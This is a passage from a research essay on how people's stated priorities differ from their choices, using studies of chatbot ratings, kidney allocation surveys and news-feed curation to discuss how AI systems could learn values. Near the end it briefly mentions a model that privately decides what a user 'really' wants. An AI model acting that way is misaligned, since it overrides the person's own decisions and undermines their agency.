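| None | Lists, headings and bold text | 1.93 |
| None | Positive tone | 0.19 |
| None | Praise for the user | 0.09 |
| None | Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

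Length had the largest weight, even though Kirk and colleagues had told the models to stay within 50 words so that length wouldn't distort the ratings. Its weight was smaller, at 1.84, when participants later compared two answers from the same model. These were short answers from models of late 2023, so the weight could be quite different for the much longer answers people get today.

The feature with a weight of −0.51 counts numbers and capitalised words, so a false date raises the score as much as a true one. The negative weight therefore doesn't mean that participants disliked facts, whose importance they rated at 89 out of 100 on average. After each conversation, participants also rated how factual their favourite opening answer had been. These ratings had almost no relation to this count (0.01 on a standardised scale) and a weak one to length (0.09). Participants had a slight tendency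 to see longer answers as more factual, like the reader in the example who infers factuality from detail.

### Three measures of the same attribute

The main question was whether people who give an attribute priority also reward it more than other people do. Most participants had put factuality and helpfulness near the top of the scale, so Chen and colleagues measured each priority against the person's own average. They then represented every attribute in three ways. For factuality, these were:

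- the text feature in the table, which counts numbers and capitalised words
- a weighted combination of all 12 text features, with more weight on the features that best predicted how factual participants thought their favourite answer was
- the reputation of the model that wrote the answer, meaning the average factuality rating that other participants gave to that model's answers when they had chosen them

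The researchers built the combination and the reputation from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so the measure never included a participant's own perceptions. They also removed the part of each perception that the rater's priorities could predict, in case people who care about factuality are quicker to notice it.

The results below are averages over the seven attributes. They show how many extra rating points people gave for a higher score on the measure if their priority for the attribute was one standard deviation higher:

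| Measure of the attribute | Tested separately | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Text feature | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Combination of 12 features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Model's reputation | 0.93 | 0.85 |

In the analysis they had planned in advance, the figure for the text features was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25. But participants who prioritised factuality gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people found factual. An analyst who had only the text features, and not the models' reputations, would have wrongly concluded that people's stated priorities had nothing to do with their ratings.

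When the researchers paired each priority with the wrong reputation, such as the importance of safety with a reputation for creativity, the average fell to −0.06, so the effect isn't just a general liking for good models. But even for the correct pairs, the extra 0.93 points is small compared with the weight on length, or with the 52 points that typically separated a participant's highest and lowest ratings in one conversation.

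The three measures also differ in quality, so the evidence doesn't establish that people describe their priorities at the level of perceptions and that only perceptions can therefore match them. A reputation averages the views of many people, which removes much of the noise, while the combination of features predicted people's perceptions poorly (correlations of 0.01 to 0.12). The difference between reputation and combination wasn't statistically significant. Participants had also rated only the answers they preferred, and a model with a good reputation for one attribute usually had a good reputation for the rest (average correlation of 0.92). Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and propose an experiment that would ask people about the same quality in general and in specific terms before they rate any answers.

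### Asking for something specific

Participants could also comment on each conversation in their own words. Chen and colleagues searched the comments for requests about length and found that 7% of people had at least once asked for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more.

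According to the fitted model, someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would have a weight on length about 6.2 points lower than someone who never raised the subject, enough to cancel the average weight of 5.56. Hardly anyone was that consistent, and one standard deviation more requests lowered the weight by only 0.78. The relationship held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so these people were not merely explaining the ratings they had just given.

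Requests made in a conversation had no detectable relation to its ratings, possibly because the comments covered the whole conversation and the ratings covered only the opening answers. The search also missed about four-fifths of the requests that a human reader would have recognised, and about a quarter of its matches were false alarms. Even so, the requests contained information about length that was missing from people's relative priorities among the seven attributes, none of which mentions length.

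Participants also reported why they had chosen their favourite answer, by rating statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". These ratings closely followed their ratings of the answer on the same attribute, with a standardised association of 0.55, but barely followed the measured features. People may be accurately reporting what they perceived, but some agreement would be expected anyway because they gave both sets of ratings at the same time and in nearly the same words.

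All of these comparisons depend on the features the researchers thought to measure. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found the features automatically instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each input using a few recurring patterns, on the differences between paired answers in seven datasets. They then used a language model to describe each pattern in words, and estimated the pattern's effect on people's choices, holding answer length constant.

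In PRISM, an answer that declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic was 14 percentage points less likely to win, and one that asserted definite opinions was 8 points less likely. Participants apparently wanted the model to engage with the topic without taking sides too firmly, a preference they could not express on a slider for "safe" or "reflects my values".

The method also shows what a dataset can't measure, such as a weight on safety when all the answers are equally safe.

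In another dataset, Community Alignment, some participants explained in writing why they preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of answers and had a language model compare each explanation with the four patterns that distinguished the two answers. By this measure, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one pattern, compared with 33.3% for four random patterns that were not present. People who explain a particular choice therefore often mention specific features of the answers. But the patterns describe differences between the answers that may not have affected the choice, so an explanation can match a pattern and still be wrong about why the person chose that answer.

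### Real differences that six conversations can't reveal

Chen and colleagues also asked whether the weight on length differs from person to person. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, they found an average weight of 0.23 and a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer shorter answers.

Yet the researchers could hardly identify these people from their estimated weights. They split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately from each half. Across the 12 features, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

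Both findings can be true. Suppose that each of 1,396 people has a coin with its own slight bias and tosses it six times. The number of heads will vary a little more from person to person than if everyone had the same coin, and in such a large group a statistician can detect the extra variation. But six tosses provide very little evidence about any one coin, and someone who gets five heads may well have an ordinary one.

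Conversations are noisy in a similar way. Each provides at most four opening answers, which differ in many ways besides length. A person's weight on length also changes from one conversation to the next by about as much as it differs between people. Chen and colleagues simulated participants with stable differences in this weight as large as the estimated ones. Even then, the weights estimated from the two halves of each participant's conversations correlated at only 0.044.

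This means that stable differences between people would account for about 4% of the variation in estimates from three conversations. A standard formula predicts how that share, $r$, grows if we have $k$ times as many conversations:

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With six conversations, $k$ is 2 and stable differences make up about 8% of the variation. For them to make up half, $k$ has to be about 22, which takes about 65 conversations. A better estimation method might need fewer, but six are clearly not enough for this one.

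The evidence for stable differences between people depends on the statistical model. When the researchers used a cruder method with fewer assumptions, the results for length were too imprecise to show whether people differed.

Such imprecise weights are of little use for prediction. A pooled model, which gave everyone the same weights, correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher 65.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues then tried to improve it:

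| Change to the pooled model | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add people's comments from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add which models the person had liked before | +0.13 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to models' reputations | +0.02 |
| Add weights fitted to the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
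| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 points is one more correct prediction in about 770. This doesn't show that everyone wants the same answers, because these methods could also fail if people differ in ways that six conversations don't reveal.

Movva and colleagues had more success by personalising one feature, whether an answer uses paragraphs or bulleted lists. They had found that people in Community Alignment disagreed about this more than about anything else. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. With 16 conversations from a person, the predictions for that person improved by up to 1.1% on a measure of how well a model ranks preferred answers above the others. This isn't directly comparable to the 0.13 points, but it makes sense that a weight is easier to learn when people differ a lot on it and there are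 more conversations.

### Testing personalised models on the same people

A small gain in predicting old ratings might still become a noticeable difference in conversation. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants almost two years later. Without knowing which was which, participants talked to four versions of Llama, an openly available language model:

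| Version | Favourite opening answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to the person's own | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | |
| Generic, with a description of the user in its instructions | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Most of the benefit came from training on everyone's ratings. Adapting the model to the individual added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and its advantage in the choice of opening answer was of borderline statistical significance. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' findings, although both studies relied on the same few conversations from 2023.

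In 2023, participants had written down how an AI should behave. When the researchers showed them these statements again, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. But people may readily agree with their own words, and, as with the repeated survey about homes, consistent accounts aren't necessarily accurate.

Participants also tended to prefer longer answers here. For every 100 extra characters, the odds that a participant would pick an opening answer were 1.57 times higher. The version with a description of the user wrote the shortest answers, and once the researchers adjusted for length, it was no longer significantly less likely than the generic version to be a participant's favourite. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about whether the descriptions were accurate. The version adapted to the individual kept a significant advantage over the generic one after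 the same adjustment, so length alone does not explain that advantage.

### Reading tastes and short passages

More choices per person should make individual tastes easier to learn. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 readers about their reading habits, favourite genres and what they valued in a text, such as rich characters or a surprising plot. Each reader then chose between 100 pairs of passages of about 150 words. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. The best model that used the survey answers to tell readers apart reached only about 62 to 63%.

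The difference is probably exaggerated. Chung and colleagues trained the more accurate model for ten rounds and reported the round that did best on the test choices. With only ten test choices, the best round can owe much of its score to luck. If they picked the round separately for each test, even a model that guessed at random in each round would seem about 74% accurate. Real rounds resemble one another, so the actual inflation is smaller by an unknown amount. A simpler model without this selection predicted about 62% of choices from a reader's own earlier ones, which is no better than the survey.

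The study doesn't show that the survey answers were very informative either. Readers agreed to some extent on which passages were better, so some of the 62% must come from tastes that most readers share. The researchers didn't test how well a model could predict a reader's choices without any information about that reader.

The survey also asked about reading in general, and much of what people value in a book can't appear in 150 words. A reader who loves surprising plots, for example, has no chance to show it with a text that short. Chung and colleagues list this kind of gap in the questions as one possible explanation, along with too few readers and survey answers that contradict the choices.

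### When both sides use the same attributes

People's stated priorities can differ from their choices even when researchers ask about exactly the attributes they varied, so differences in the level of description don't explain every mismatch. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) described 16 emails that differed in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the other person, and whether they were routine. Fifty people each made 15 choices between two emails, picking the one they would rather have an AI help them draft, and then ranked the four attributes by importance.

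Participants ranked urgency highest, with an average rank of 2.06, followed closely by effort at 2.18. In their choices, effort had the strongest influence and urgency had no detectable effect. Weights based on the rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 61.3% for weights based on behaviour.

Participants' clear mistake was about urgency. They were right to put effort well above the other two attributes, whose ranks must have averaged 2.88 because the four ranks add up to ten. Lai and colleagues therefore overstate the mismatch when they call it a complete inversion.

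Individual participants may not have been mistaken even about that. The researchers estimated the influence of urgency from everyone's choices together, so the preferences of people who want help with urgent emails and people who would rather write them themselves would cancel out. Participants did mention urgency more often than anything else when they explained individual choices. With only 15 choices from each person, it is hard to tell whether they misjudged how urgency affected their own choices or had different preferences about it.

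## Using accounts and choices together to learn values

Suppose a participant in a kidney survey says she gives life-years a weight of 0.30, but fitting a model to her choices yields a weight of 0.50. A developer who wants an AI system to follow her values could use either number or one in between. The best option depends on why the two numbers differ.

### Finding the cause of a gap

The gap of 0.20 between her stated and revealed weights may be due to chance. If the standard error is 0.10 for the stated weight and 0.05 for the revealed one, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10² + 0.05²), or about 0.11. The gap is 1.8 times that, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 7% of the time. With eight attributes, the chance that at least one shows a gap this large is close to 50%.

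If the gap is too large for chance, the analyst can look for these causes:

| Possible cause | What would reveal it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choices | She answers the same question differently within one session, and simulated people with perfect self-knowledge show gaps as large as hers | Ask more questions, and rely less on the revealed weight |
| Wrong decision rule | The model's errors cluster in particular questions, and another rule predicts new choices better | Fit that rule |
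| Coarse scale | She has the order of the attributes right and only the sizes wrong | Compare ranks, or ask for ratios |
| Different descriptions | Her account fits her choices once the analyst measures the qualities she perceived | Measure perceptions, or ask about specific features |
| Changed preferences | Her account fits her later choices better than her earlier ones | Ask what changed and why |
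| Mistaken account | The gap remains after all the other checks | Use her choices to predict what she will do, and show her the gap |
| Account of an ideal | Her answer matches what she says *should* count | Ask separately what did count and what should |

Repeated questions can separate noise from changed preferences if they appear more than once per session, as they did in the survey by Keswani and colleagues. A participant who picks patient A both times on Monday and patient B both times on Wednesday has probably changed her mind, while one who picks each patient once on each day is probably inconsistent. One comparison is weak evidence, and six over five sessions are more informative.

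The same design could help distinguish fatigue from reflection. If a participant simplifies her choices because she is tired, she should do so more towards the end of each session and return to her usual pattern at the start of the next. If her choices change because she has reflected on them, the change should last.

Analysts usually need to design questions to detect a wrong decision rule. A participant who considers only whether a patient has any dependents treats one child and three children alike, but a model that adds the same weight for each child predicts a clear preference for the patient with three. An analyst can ask the participant to choose between a patient with three children and a patient who has one child but would gain slightly more years of life. If the participant keeps choosing the patient with one child, the model is probably wrong to add the same weight for each child.

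A mistaken account is the hardest cause to establish, because the analyst has to rule out the others first. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, if people lack self-knowledge, their accounts should match their behaviour poorly even when researchers measure the attributes as people perceive them and can estimate each person's weights reliably. In that study, six conversations per person were too few to estimate the weights reliably. A more direct check is to test whether other people's accounts predict a participant's new choices better than her own account does. If they do, she is probably wrong about herself.

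### Why choices alone can't show what someone values

Even knowing what a person would do in every situation wouldn't show what the person values, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe the person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the actions. For any set of actions and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into those actions, because one possible planner produces the same actions no matter what the person wants.

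A participant who always gives the kidney to the patient with more years to gain may be trying to save as many years of life as possible and always picking the best option for that goal. He could also be trying to save as few years as possible and always picking the worst option for that goal. More generally, someone who always picks the best option for a goal makes the same choices as someone who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst option for it.

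The logistic model has the same problem if we write a person's consistency as a separate number, $\theta$:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \theta \sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F - B_F)$$

With $\theta = 1$ and a weight of 0.08 per year, a patient who would gain ten more years than the other has log-odds of 0.8, or a 69% chance, of getting the kidney. With $\theta = -1$ and a weight of −0.08, the log-odds are also 0.8. Asking more questions wouldn't distinguish the two versions, because they give the same probabilities for every possible question.

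Preferring the simplest explanation that fits would not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By that standard, the perverse version is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. Some empty explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and just acts this way, or that he wants to do exactly what he does.

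A believable explanation has to be longer because it must specify the size of every bias. In one anchoring experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full explanation of their behavior would have to state how large the effect was for each product and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The result about minus signs holds for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments for their conjecture that believable explanations are always more complicated. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about their result, compares the competing explanations to two theories of physics that make identical predictions. Choosing between such theories makes no practical difference, but a developer who picks the wrong set of values will build a system that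 works against the person.

Nobody would believe that an ordinary survey participant was trying to waste kidneys. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly interpret one another and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Choice models also contain such assumptions. Analysts who use the logistic model assume that $\theta$ is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they prefer. Cousins and colleagues require that the order of the two patients makes no difference, so their model can't represent a habit of favouring the patient on the left. They say that their axioms are partly prescriptive. Excluding position is surely right when allocating kidneys, but it is a judgment about what should count, and the researchers couldn't have learned it from the choices.

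In practice, the difficulty usually comes from smaller mistakes, as with the participant who passes over former drinkers. If his revealed weight on past drinking is −0.5, he may endorse all of it, none of it, or only −0.2, with the other −0.3 coming from prejudice. A system designed to follow his values without his mistakes should treat former drinkers differently in each case.

### What an account adds

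The participant could settle this by explaining that he held the drinking against patients and thinks he was wrong to. But giving an account is also a form of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it as well. A man who wants to waste years of life and always lies about it would give the same account as an honest man who wants to save them. An account therefore helps only if we assume something about how it relates to what the person wants, and the assumption depends on what we use the account for:

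| What we want to learn | What we have to assume | Can new choices test the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an attribute counted for or against an option | The person usually knows this and reports it honestly | Yes, if people tend to choose what they prefer |
| How much the attribute counted | The report is honest, and its errors don't lean one way | Partly |
| Whether the person approves of its influence | The person can tell what did count from what should, and is honest about both | No |

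The last row contains the information that developers need most to learn values, but research on self-knowledge helps them least there. If a participant says that he disapproves of his own prejudice, he might only want to sound fair, and no further choice between patients can confirm that he means it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against simply adopting people's assessments of themselves. These assessments can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. In an experiment on gambles, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after the researchers argued for the other one. This is a good reason to ask people more than once and in different ways, but a weaker reason to disregard what they say, because choices between the same two patients also change from day to day. And a participant who changes his mind after hearing a good argument may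 understand his values better than he did before.

### Averaging the two weights

If both weights are imperfect measurements of the same thing, the analyst can combine them in the way that hierarchical Bayes estimation combines a person with a group, with each number counting in proportion to its precision. For the participant who reported 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, and whose choices gave 0.50 with a standard error of 0.05, the precisions are 1/0.10² = 100 and 1/0.05² = 400:

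$$\frac{100 \times 0.30 + 400 \times 0.50}{100 + 400} = 0.46, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{100 + 400}} \approx 0.045$$

The result is close to the revealed weight because that was the more precise of the two. Her account also reduces the standard error a little, from 0.05 to 0.045.

An account is more useful when a participant has made few choices. In the earlier example of hierarchical Bayes estimation, a participant with a true weight of 0.9 got an estimate of 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.18, because the group's average pulled it down. If he also reports a weight of 0.9, and we give his report a standard error of 0.2, the estimate rises to 0.63. People with unusual priorities have the most to gain, because a short survey otherwise makes their weights look closer to the average than they are.

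The calculation is correct only if both numbers measure the same quantity and their errors are independent. Suppose our first participant worked out her answer by recalling the choices she had just made. If those choices happened to overstate how much life-years matter to her, the revealed weight and her report will both be too high. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best estimate excludes her account and leaves the weight at 0.50. An account adds most when it draws on something other than the choices, such as what she noticed while deciding.

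Analysts can also easily underestimate the standard error of a stated weight. Asking for the weight twice and measuring how much the answer changes misses errors that the participant repeats. If her true weight is 0.50 and a coarse scale makes her report 0.30 every time, the average of 0.46 is less accurate than the estimate from her choices alone, even though its small standard error makes it look more accurate.

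Averaging a participant's stated weight with the weight inferred from her choices makes no sense if she was reporting an ideal. If life-years had a weight of 0.50 in her choices and she thinks it should be 0.30, a weighted average of 0.46 describes neither her choices nor her ideal. The analyst should keep the two weights separate and find out which one she wants the system to use.

### Learning from reasons

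People give reasons more often than numbers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a way to learn from pairwise comparisons and the reasons for them. The options are trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. A Bradley–Terry model uses their scores to calculate the probability that each will be chosen.

Reasons can help most when attributes are correlated. In the badly designed survey described earlier, every patient with children would gain 20 years and every childless patient would gain 10. A participant's choices can't show whether she cares about patients having children or about the years gained, but she could explain which in one sentence.

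The usual test, predicting choices the model hasn't seen, can easily miss this benefit. In that survey, a model based only on children and a model based only on years gained make the same prediction for every question. Choosing the right model therefore doesn't improve accuracy until a question includes a childless patient who would gain 20 years. To test whether reasons help, researchers should include new combinations of attributes in the held-out questions.

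Accounts have brought only modest gains in predicting ordinary held-out choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that people's comments on their other conversations improved predictions by only 0.13 percentage points. In the 2026 study of heart allocation, written explanations didn't help language models outperform simple linear weights. The first test used conversations similar to those the model had learned from, so it may understate what comments could add elsewhere. But stated reasons can also make predictions worse. If the participant says "children" when she was responding to years, a model that relies on her explanation will be wrong about those new patients.

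Some researchers also simulate the user. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* allows a "proxy" to replace the human. A proxy that always gives its true reason is good for checking that the algorithm works, but a developer also needs to know how well the algorithm works when people misremember their reasons.

### Showing people what a model has learned

Developers can also work in the other direction and describe a fitted model in words for the person to correct. *From Weights to Words* (2026) is about expressing a preference model's inferences in natural language and editing them. It uses prompts to elicit several reasons why someone might choose option A and several for option B, each based on a single preference or taste. Other versions of the prompts elicit reasons based on personal values or a brief description of a person. They rule out bare verdicts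 such as "This option is better", which would fit any choice.

Offering people ready-made reasons means they don't have to put their own into words, and each reason is specific enough to check against new choices. But people may accept whichever reasons sound plausible, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict. Researchers could measure this by including some reasons that the person's choices contradict.

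Once people can edit a model of their choices, the version that predicts best may not be the one they approve of. Suppose a participant's model includes the sentence "gives former drinkers lower priority", and he deletes it because he is ashamed of it. The original model might predict 85% of his new choices and the edited one only 80%, even though the edited one is closer to what he wants. A researcher who looked only at prediction would conclude that his edit had made the model worse. But his approval of the edited model doesn't show whether he corrected a prejudice or just denied it. Researchers therefore need to test both prediction and approval, and to know whether he meant the edit to describe his choices or to improve on them.

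Approval is also hard to measure well. People readily agree with statements they recognise as their own, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that many would also accept a description that someone had secretly altered. In a stricter test, researchers could show the participant several pairs of patients on which the original and edited models disagree, and ask which decisions he stands by without telling him which model made each one.

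People may also care about how a system reaches its decisions. Cousins and colleagues quote a participant from the kidney interviews who worried that AI systems reason differently from people and might set priorities that the participant wouldn't share. The researchers' own model and the logistic model predicted one participant's choices almost equally well, but described that person's reasoning quite differently. If the participant recognised only one of the descriptions, that would be a reason to prefer it.

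### People who click on posts they don't want

The conflict between choices and accounts is familiar from social media, where algorithms learn what to show people from what they click on. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this conflict in Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts from the same kinds of source and divided ten coins among them according to how much content like each post they wanted in their ideal feed.

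Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but didn't engage with them significantly more. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news in the first task but gave that category at most one coin in the second. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 had such a gap.

This doesn't mean that nine in ten young people click on things they don't want. Ten coins for eight posts is an average of 1.25 each, so if the researchers applied the limit to each type of source separately, a participant with no preferences could easily fall under it. The tasks also differed in their instructions, as the researchers told people to engage instinctively, against a visible timer, and then asked them to plan an ideal feed. People may also comment on a post because they object to it. And since the coins were for an ideal feed, participants may have known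 well what attracted their clicks. One participant had once liked a conspiracy post and then got many similar ones, which they didn't want.

Kim and colleagues deliberately interviewed only people with a gap, choosing 20 of them. Each participant chose an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for that user. Participants then compared this feed with one that ranked the same posts by the engagement they had originally received.

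The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top. They resembled the engagement feed less than random orderings did, and they included a similar mix of left- and right-wing sources, which counts against the worry that people would ask only for views they share. Most participants were more satisfied with the feed they had made. This is weak endorsement, because they were comparing their own work with a feed that nobody had adapted to the imaginary user. They were also deciding what someone else should read, and the study didn't test whether they would enjoy such a feed themselves or keep using it.

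### Whether to follow choices or accounts

People who favour relying on choices can point out that asking for serious news in an interview is easier than reading it after work. Using choices also requires no extra effort from users and reveals preferences that nobody thought to ask about, such as the preference for longer answers from AI systems. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour-based algorithms find relevant material quickly and reduce information overload.

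A system that pushes people toward higher values can also fail to respect them. One participant saw social media as a source of fun, not news, and it would be patronising to keep showing such a person fact-checks. Someone who says they ought to read more science may not want a machine to hold them to it.

But people can only choose among the options they have, with the information they have. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reviews several ways this can keep choices from reflecting values. People may be misinformed, may have adapted their wishes to limited circumstances, or may be giving up one value for another. In two experiments Li cites, about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

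In the news-feed study, two participants wanted to build an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so they ended up with much the same posts as the engagement feed. A system given their goal and the outlets' track records could build the feed they wanted, instead of repeating their mistake by copying their choices.

The best argument for following people's accounts is that a statement of what someone wants can apply to situations in which they would choose badly, and can stand in for what they would choose after careful thought. Reasons also help developers judge whether a preference should guide an AI system at all. Li describes a proposal to train AI on "thick" values, which come with an explanation of why they deserve to be norms, because a preference without one may result from manipulation or addiction.

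People's accounts are also an imperfect guide to their values. Asking people about every post they see isn't feasible, and general statements can be ambiguous. For example, "balanced" could mean equal space for two parties or equal space for true and false claims. Some people haven't formed a view. One participant in the news-feed study said that many users have no strong preference, and another said that people may feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others. Li adds that when developers ask groups to state their values, the result may depend on how well equipped each group is to do so.

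The decision is also political, because whoever makes it may profit from it. Participants in the news-feed study suspected that platforms follow clicks because clicks bring in money. A developer could similarly misuse people's accounts by asking questions that lead them to approve of what the product already does.

Neither people's accounts nor their choices should always take priority. When a person didn't know that she liked longer answers, her choices are better evidence of her taste than her account is. But when a person knows about an influence and rejects it, as with the prejudice against drinkers, following his choices means building in something he has asked to leave out. A developer with only one stated weight and one revealed weight often can't tell these cases apart.

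### Asking the person to decide

The remaining option is to show people where their accounts and choices conflict and let them resolve it. OpenAI took a similar position in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its AI models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The Model Spec still treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

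*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's guidance for when a user might want something different on reflection. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it later. But it should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made". According to the Spec, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency.

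An instruction has some advantages over both signals in a choice experiment, since it is more specific than a general priority and more deliberate than a click, and the person can take it back. The evidence on length fits this view. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, while their general priorities did not indicate how they would weigh it. But length is easy to name and notice, whereas an instruction to be fair to kidney patients would leave most of what fairness requires undecided.

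The Model Spec is also an aspiration. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Mowshowitz broadly approves of it but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Cases where people's accounts conflict with their choices are often difficult.

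Asking has drawbacks too, so a developer should ask only when the conflict would affect a decision. In Cash and Oppenheimer's studies of jobs, homes, partners and colleges, stated and revealed weights led to different decisions in only about one choice in six. A system could use either set of weights for the other choices. It could also ask about a news feed as a whole instead of each post. One participant suggested a slider for how varied the feed should be.

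The question should also be concrete, because a general one such as "Does drinking matter to you?" invites the participant to describe an ideal. A developer could show him two patients who differ in their past drinking and in the years of life they would gain, explain that his past choices would give the kidney to one and his stated weights would give it to the other, and ask which decision he would defend. The developer should vary which decision comes first and ask again on another day, because the answer may depend on how the question is asked. The participant may stand by his choices, stand by his account, or say that he now thinks both were wrong. If he doesn't know, the developer can keep both sets of weights and have the system pass to a human any case where the two sets lead to different decisions.
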